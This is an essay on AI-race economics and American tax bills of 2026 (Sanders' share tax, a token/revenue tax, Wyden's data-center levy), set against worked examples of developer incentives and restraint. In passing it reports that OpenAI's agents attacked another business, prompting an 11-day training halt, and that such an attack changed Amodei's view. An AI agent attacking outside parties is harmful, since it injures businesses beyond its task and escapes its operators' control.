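The developers with the strongest formal commitment to a mission did the most to slow down. Anthropic's founders control a company with a stated public purpose, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI. Both accepted delays, while Google, which belongs to a conventional public company, did not visibly do so. This counts against the idea that conviction makes a developer race harder, and gives some support to the 2023 forecast that developers would coordinate more easily without the profit motive.

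But the same convictions keep Anthropic competing at the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful development is possible and its rivals copy its practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A developer with this strategy has a reason to stay at the frontier even if a tax takes most of its profits.

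Musk fits the claim differently. He also talks of a mission, but there is no sign that he gave up anything for the slowdown he endorsed. His contrast with Anthropic's founders suggests that what the person controlling a developer believes matters more than how strongly they believe it.

With only five developers, other differences could explain the pattern just as well. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI were both near the front of the field. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a developer has more room for safety if its lead is large. But Google was also near the front, and no developer had a large lead, so position alone is a weak explanation.

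Security incidents better explain why OpenAI stopped training for 11 days. Its agents had just attacked another business, so it had to repair its systems and could face lawsuits. Even a company that cared only about profit might have paused under those conditions. Anthropic also had incidents during the summer, but Amodei said that none had caused its six-week delay. That makes the delay the best evidence of voluntary restraint in 2026, although Anthropic could still shorten or extend it.

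Supporting a slowdown for everyone says very little about motive, as the worked example shows.

| | Profit-seeker's expected gain | Ideologically driven developer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 1 | 24 |
| It alone halves its spending | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| All four halve their spending | 5.5 | 42 |

*Author's calculation from the worked example, before any tax. In the second row, the other three developers don't change their spending.*

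Halving every developer's spending leaves their chances of winning unchanged, as with the effort tax, so every developer, whatever its motive, should favor such an agreement. A developer that slows down alone lowers its own chance of winning, so the delays and pauses are better evidence of restraint than the replies to Amodei's essay.

A common rule may also favor the companies that help write it. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who says that rules suited to developers with large legal teams let incumbents keep newcomers out. Amodei's proposals cover frontier AI, so most start-ups would not have to follow them now, but a company trying to reach the frontier would.

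### Money, danger, rivals and law

None of the decisions to slow down followed a change in taxes, so they don't measure responsiveness to money. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. If that is true, a lower after-tax return would probably have little effect on Anthropic's founders, at least until investors withdraw. But the founders reacted to other things, and a developer whose responsiveness to money is near zero in the worked example could still slow down for those reasons.

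One reason developers offered to slow down was evidence of danger. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down after an attack by a rival's agents, and he promises that Anthropic will stop if it concludes that nobody can build AI safely. But the people who control a developer also interpret the evidence, and someone certain that AI must come soon could see the same incident as only a bug to fix. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely nor why he expects to notice if he is wrong.

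Rivals' promises also had some effect. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators and complained that it didn't know its rivals' standards, which suggests that it would do more if it could check what they were doing. It has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and wants to base common thresholds partly on that measure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of openness makes a race between two bitter rivals more dangerous, raising the risk from 50 to 67 percent in the table above. However, OpenAI's openness is meant to help developers verify agreements, and the model doesn't include any.

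Developers can't agree on a common pace entirely by themselves. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that they might need limited exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In November, Amodei asked Congress for a frontier AI law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and let regulators block the training or release of models without adequate safeguards. The law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help build its successor.

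A waiting period's effect doesn't depend on how much a developer cares about money, so it could restrain one that a profit tax would not. Like a profit tax, though, it would reach only developers within the country's jurisdiction. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. Four 90-day waits add up to almost a year, although the actual delay to progress would be shorter because people and older models could keep working during the waits.

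## The American tax bills of 2026 and whom each would drive out

The leading independent AI developers in the United States, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit (Ramzanali, 2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The federal rate is 21 percent, but Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* cites effective rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon.

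A higher tax on profits would therefore fall mainly on the big technology companies at first. OpenAI and Anthropic would be exempt in practice because of their losses. Any pressure on them would come from the tax that investors expect them to pay later, and that amount depends on which tax Congress chooses.

Proposals multiplied in 2026, and their prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and President Trump could veto any that pass.

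### A tax on windfall profits

A windfall profits tax is an extra levy on profits above a level that lawmakers regard as normal. It is among Ramzanali's 34 options, but no bill in Congress appears to apply one to AI. The nearest equivalent is the *Big Oil Windfall Profits Tax Act* (2026), a Senate bill from March that would tax crude oil and return the money to individual taxpayers, according to Congress Docket.

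In a race, such a tax would work like a prize tax even if it exempted the normal return. In the earlier example of ten developers competing for one prize, a 50 percent tax on the winner's whole profit cut each developer's expected payback from $110 million to $60 million. If the winner could first deduct a normal return of $10 million on its stake, the expected payback would be $60.5 million. The deduction hardly helps because it applies only to the winner's stake, not to the stakes the other nine lost.

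Only developers with large profits would owe the tax, so independent developers would not owe it today. It would have little effect on an owner indifferent to returns as long as the money lasted, and a laboratory with no sales would owe nothing. To tax Meta, the tax authority would also have to decide how much of the company's advertising profit came from AI.

### A tax payable in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is the most drastic proposal in the U.S. Senate. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to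 give the Treasury an equal number.

FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action on the bill since June 18, when the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

The effect on the race would depend on where a developer got its money. Suppose the Treasury has taken its half of a company worth $100 billion, leaving private shareholders with $50 billion. If the company spends $10 billion of its own cash on a new model, the Treasury bears half of the cost and receives half of the model's value. The private shareholders gain if the model is worth more than $10 billion, just as they would without the tax. When a company pays for a model with its own cash, the Treasury's stake therefore works like a cash-flow tax.

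If the company instead raises the $10 billion by selling shares, the Treasury gets half of the model's value without paying anything. The new investors need a stake worth $10 billion, so the model must be worth at least $20 billion before the existing private shareholders break even. The Treasury's stake then works like a prize tax. The bill would therefore favor developers that already have cash, such as Anthropic after its share sale, over newcomers that still have to raise it. It would also encourage borrowing, since the Treasury as a shareholder would bear half the cost of the debt.

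A laboratory with no sales would escape the tax, however much computing power it used. The threshold could even discourage a developer from selling anything. A developer worth $10 billion with receipts of $195 million would lose half its value if it sold another $6 million and crossed the threshold. An owner who could fund the work privately could easily avoid the tax by keeping sales below the threshold, but a profit-seeking owner could not do so for long without giving up the profit.

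### Public votes

The Treasury's shares would carry votes, which an independent commission of seven would cast. The commission would put as many directors on each board as the votes allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so hurt the company's financial interests.

Ordinary taxes don't affect control, so an owner indifferent to returns would feel this clause most. The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. Musk's 82.4 percent of the votes at SpaceX would become 41.2 percent. Anthropic's founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters through a single share. If the Treasury received a second share of the same class and the two split those votes equally, the founders would have about 25 percent from their share.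 The government would have exactly half of all votes, enough to block a decision that needs a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

To see how votes change the selection effect, suppose in the worked example that losing half the votes also halves the non-monetary value of winning, from 50 to 25.

| | Race paid for with new shares | Race paid for with the company's cash |
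|---|---|---|
| Treasury's shares carry no votes | Total spending 50, profit-seekers leave | Total spending 100, profit-seekers leave |
| Treasury's shares carry votes | Total spending 45, all four stay | Total spending 90, all four stay |

*Author's calculation from the worked example. Without a tax, total spending is 90 and all four take part.*

With votes, both kinds of developer lose half of what they want from winning, so each profit-seeker keeps its 10 percent chance. The assumption that both lose half is most plausible for owners who want to decide what AI does. An owner who mainly wants AI to arrive soon, or wants the credit for building it, might lose much less.

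Another clause would bar the commission from voting in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. Developers lose less by slowing down together than by slowing down alone, so this clause could rule out the most useful way to slow the race. It isn't clear whether the commission could demand the same safety rule from each company separately.

### Separating AI from other businesses

The Sanders bill would also require each company it covers to separate its AI business from its other businesses within 90 days. The AI company could not have a parent with another business, share officers or directors with one, or enter joint ventures outside AI. This would stop an owner from paying for AI out of another company's profits.

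The clause would have its largest effect on Meta, which pays for AI out of its advertising income. But Meta uses much of its AI to place advertisements, so whether it reached the $200 million threshold would depend on how the Treasury counted revenue, which the bill leaves to regulations. Separating SpaceX's AI business from its other businesses would have cost little in 2025, because the others had no money left over for AI. But Musk could not run or sit on the board of both companies.

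An owner could still invest a personal fortune. Musk could in principle sell shares in the rocket company and buy new shares in the AI company, but the Treasury would then receive as many new shares without paying for them.

The separation would also stop profit-seeking conglomerates from funding their own laboratories. Google's laboratory would lose funding from search profits. If Microsoft's minority stake in OpenAI counted as ownership by a company with other businesses, Microsoft might have to sell it. Forcing out strategic investors such as Microsoft would make frontier developers more dependent on investors who want only a financial return.

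### Objections and replies

The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* that the bill would apply to Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. It also argues that companies can hardly stay profitable if public directors vote against the companies' financial interests, and that the fund would then fail. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns of slower innovation.

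Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion. He told AP in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* that the public would not lose money in a crash. The Treasury would pay nothing for its shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue failing companies. But a fall in the shares' value would still reduce the yearly payments he has promised. Perticone points out in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI* that Sanders's separate proposal to halt new AI data centers would lower the value of the same companies. Asked how the two proposals fit together, Sanders seemed to have no ready answer.

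Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, another libertarian organization, doubts that the government can regulate companies fairly while it owns part of them. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports DeHaven's point that the government also buys from these companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. DeHaven adds that Alaska and Norway built their funds on resources the state already owned or controlled. Under the bill's reasoning, AI is a public resource too, because developers trained it on everyone's writing, art and research.

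That answer supports sharing the money but doesn't address the conflict of interest. During the dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, a commission with half the votes could have pressed the company from inside. The president would choose all seven commissioners from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. These rules provide some protection, but public control would still replace some owners' convictions with those of politicians.

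Sen. Bernie Sanders considers this an improvement. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* quotes him as saying that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the technology's future without democratic input. His worry is close to the one behind the claim that taxing profits selects for ideologically driven developers, but he applies it to today's owners, whatever their motives.

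### A tax on tokens or revenue

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would impose a much smaller levy. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it on August 6, and the House referred it to two committees. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* lists no votes on the bill. Large AI companies would pay the greater of 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

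A company owes a tax on revenue whether or not it earns a profit. If a company has sales of $100 and costs of $98, it earns $2, a margin of 2 percent. A 3 percent tax on its revenue is $3, which is 150 percent of the profit and leaves the company with a loss of $1.

| Profit margin | Profit on sales of $100 | Tax | Share of profit taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 | $3 | 150% |
| 6% | $6 | $3 | 50% |
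| 20% | $20 | $3 | 15% |
| 50% | $50 | $3 | 6% |

*Author's calculation for a 3 percent tax on revenue, if prices and sales stay the same.*

For the winner of a race, the revenue tax would work like a prize tax whose rate depended on the winner's margin before subtracting what it had spent on the race. In the worked example, profit-seekers left at a prize tax of 50 percent. The revenue tax would reach that level if the margin was as low as 6 percent. At a 20 percent margin, it would lower each profit-seeker's chance of winning from 10 to 8 percent. Developers could also cover the tax by raising prices about 3.1 percent, provided customers didn't buy less.

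The tax would currently be small compared with what developers spend. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a 3 percent tax would be about $2 billion a year, while its commitments for computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months are about $70 billion. The tax would hardly affect an owner indifferent to returns or most profit-seekers who expected high margins. If AI put many people out of work, the tax rate would rise, taking more from the winning developer when its technology was most valuable.

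A laboratory with no sales might escape the tax, depending on which tokens count. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to the tokens that companies sell. PolicyRisk's summary refers to tokens processed, which could include those a developer uses internally, for example to build its next model. Even on that reading, a company might pay little, because the tax is 2 percent of the tokens' market value. The tax applies to companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain large models, with exceptions for some research and nonprofit uses. Those exceptions could help a nonprofit developer outlast its rivals, just as tax exemption helps nonprofit hospitals.

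For models that anyone can download, the bill would instead tax the companies that use them to cut workforce costs. American companies could therefore owe tax for using DeepSeek's free models, which would reduce their incentive to switch to them from American models.

Other economists think a tax confined to AI is the wrong tool. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon at Brookings think it would slow the adoption of AI but might raise too little to help much with the national debt. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the House bill, replies that the tax would raise little only if the predicted job losses did not happen.

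### Wyden's levy on data centers

Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee in 2027, wants to tax the computing itself. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) outlined a low single-digit tax on the gross receipts of American data centers. Wyden has since published a discussion draft with Senators Schumer, Bennet and Warren, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). The draft does not specify a rate, but Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) notes that the rate would be higher for data centers used by hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud networks.

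A company that runs models in its own data center doesn't bill itself, so it would have no receipts to tax. The staff's solution is a minimum taxable amount based on costs. The tax authority would add up part of the cost of buildings and equipment, plus rent, wages and electricity, and add a profit margin. The company would pay tax on this total if it exceeded actual receipts. If these costs were $10 billion a year, the margin 10 percent and the tax rate 3 percent, the company would owe $330 million even if it sold nothing.

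This is an effort tax, and it would make computing 3.3 percent more expensive for this company, whether its controllers wanted profit or power. If every developer in the worked example faced the same increase, total spending would fall from 90 to about 87, and nobody's chance of winning would change. A higher rate for hyperscalers would shift the odds, as baseball's luxury tax does by charging only the biggest spenders. Developers that rent from hyperscalers would probably pay part of the extra tax through higher rents.

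A laboratory with no sales would avoid the minimum only if it were small enough. In the white paper's examples, the minimum would apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets and to data centers used mainly by companies that spend at least $2 billion a year on such services. A private laboratory with a $20 billion data center might fall below both limits, depending on how Congress defined that spending. The proposal covers data centers in space that serve American customers but does not settle how to treat data centers in other countries.

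Other members of Congress have proposed heavier or lighter versions. Senator Ruben Gallego's white paper suggests a tax of 10 percent on data center revenue. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a Time article that bigger data centers should pay more, according to Jacobs in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Representative Andrea Salinas introduced the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, which would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour. Under her bill, SpaceX would owe about $150 million a year if all 1.7 gigawatts of its computing capacity ran around the clock. That is roughly 0.2 percent of what the company was spending on AI infrastructure in late 2026, which is too little to slow any developer down.

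Wyden's draft would also end several tax breaks for data centers, most importantly bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) would do the same for AI data centers, except those that meet a strict green-building standard. Akin cites an estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, and considers such changes easier to pass than a new tax.

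Ending bonus depreciation would cost profitable companies more than unprofitable ones. A company that pays the 21 percent rate and buys $10 billion of equipment now saves $2.1 billion immediately by deducting the full price. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the savings would be worth about $1.75 billion today at an interest rate of 10 percent. The difference of about $350 million would in effect raise the price of the equipment by 3.5 percent. A developer with no taxable income would lose little, since it can't use the deduction yet. The change would therefore reduce the advantage of developers inside profitable conglomerates over independent ones, and make it less attractive for Zuckerberg to put Meta's advertising profits into AI.

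Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supports Wyden's tax. Leddy reports the Tax Foundation's objection that neither Wyden's nor Warner's proposal covers data centers abroad, so both could push investment out of the country. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute has a similar worry about blocking data centers, but he favors ending their subsidies because he expects companies to build them anyway. Wyden's staff likewise expect construction to continue under the tax. They are probably right if the rate is low, but a tax high enough to slow the race noticeably would also give developers a strong reason to build abroad.

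### What a legislator could choose

For a legislator who wanted revenue without handing the frontier to ideologically driven developers, the most direct option would be to tax effort. This changes the odds least and reaches owners who don't care about profit, but it also delays useful models and makes computing for safety tests more expensive. A credit for safety research would help, though it would give developers a reason to label as much of their work as possible as safety research.

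Fully refunding losses keeps independent developers from falling behind conglomerates, but it also subsidizes owners who would race at a loss. In the worked example, full refunds at a 50 percent tax rate doubled total spending compared with no deductions, and profit-seekers left soonest when only the winner could deduct. So a legislator who limits refunds should also limit the winner's deductions, even though this will discourage risky projects with good prospects.

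The government could restrain a determined owner without lowering investors' returns by taking only control rights. President Trump has already taken "golden shares", which usually carry special powers such as a veto, in companies he considers vital. If such a share halved the non-monetary value of winning but left the money prize unchanged, each profit-seeker's chance of winning in the worked example would rise from 10 to 17 percent, whereas a profit tax would lower it. But the government would raise no money, and whoever controlled the share could misuse it.

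Regulators could require a license for training, with conditions such as independent tests or a waiting period, and refuse it to developers that didn't meet them. If the requirement depended on computing power rather than revenue, it would also apply to laboratories with no sales. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act discussion draft section by section* would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law and defines "independent verification organizations", which could carry out the checks. Licensing would slow research and favor companies that can afford large legal teams. Regulators would also need to understand the risks well enough to know when to refuse a license.

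Taxing all capital more heavily, as Patel and Gordon suggest, would give profit-seekers less reason to leave AI. In the earlier example of a single project, a 50 percent tax left a return of 7.5 percent, against 10 percent elsewhere. If the same tax also cut the return elsewhere to 5 percent, the profit-seeker would stay. ITEP, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, wants to tax gains on shares that owners haven't sold too, which would reach the founders' fortunes long before their companies paid much tax. But a broader tax would discourage investment in the rest of the economy, and owners would still keep all the non-monetary value of winning.

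| Design | Works most like | Would an owner indifferent to returns feel it? | Does a laboratory with no sales escape? | Effect on profit-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall profits tax | Prize tax | Hardly, unless the owner needs investors | Yes | Leave if the rate is high |
| Sanders: half the shares, with votes | Prize tax on new shares, cash-flow tax on spending from cash | Yes, through lost votes and the separation of businesses | Yes | Lower returns, but weaker ideologically driven rivals |
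| House bill: tokens or revenue | Small prize tax | Hardly | Probably | Small at high margins, severe at low ones |
| Wyden: data center receipts | Effort tax | Yes | Only if it is small | Little change if all pay the same rate |
| Ending bonus depreciation | Effort tax on companies with taxable profits | Yes, if another business pays for AI | Yes, unless its parent is profitable | Conglomerates lose part of their advantage |
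| Golden share | Tax on control | Yes | Depends on the rules | Better odds of winning |
| License conditions | Limit on effort | Yes | No, if the test is computing power | Small companies find it hardest to comply |
| Higher taxes on all capital | Prize tax on every investment | Hardly | Yes | Less reason to leave AI |
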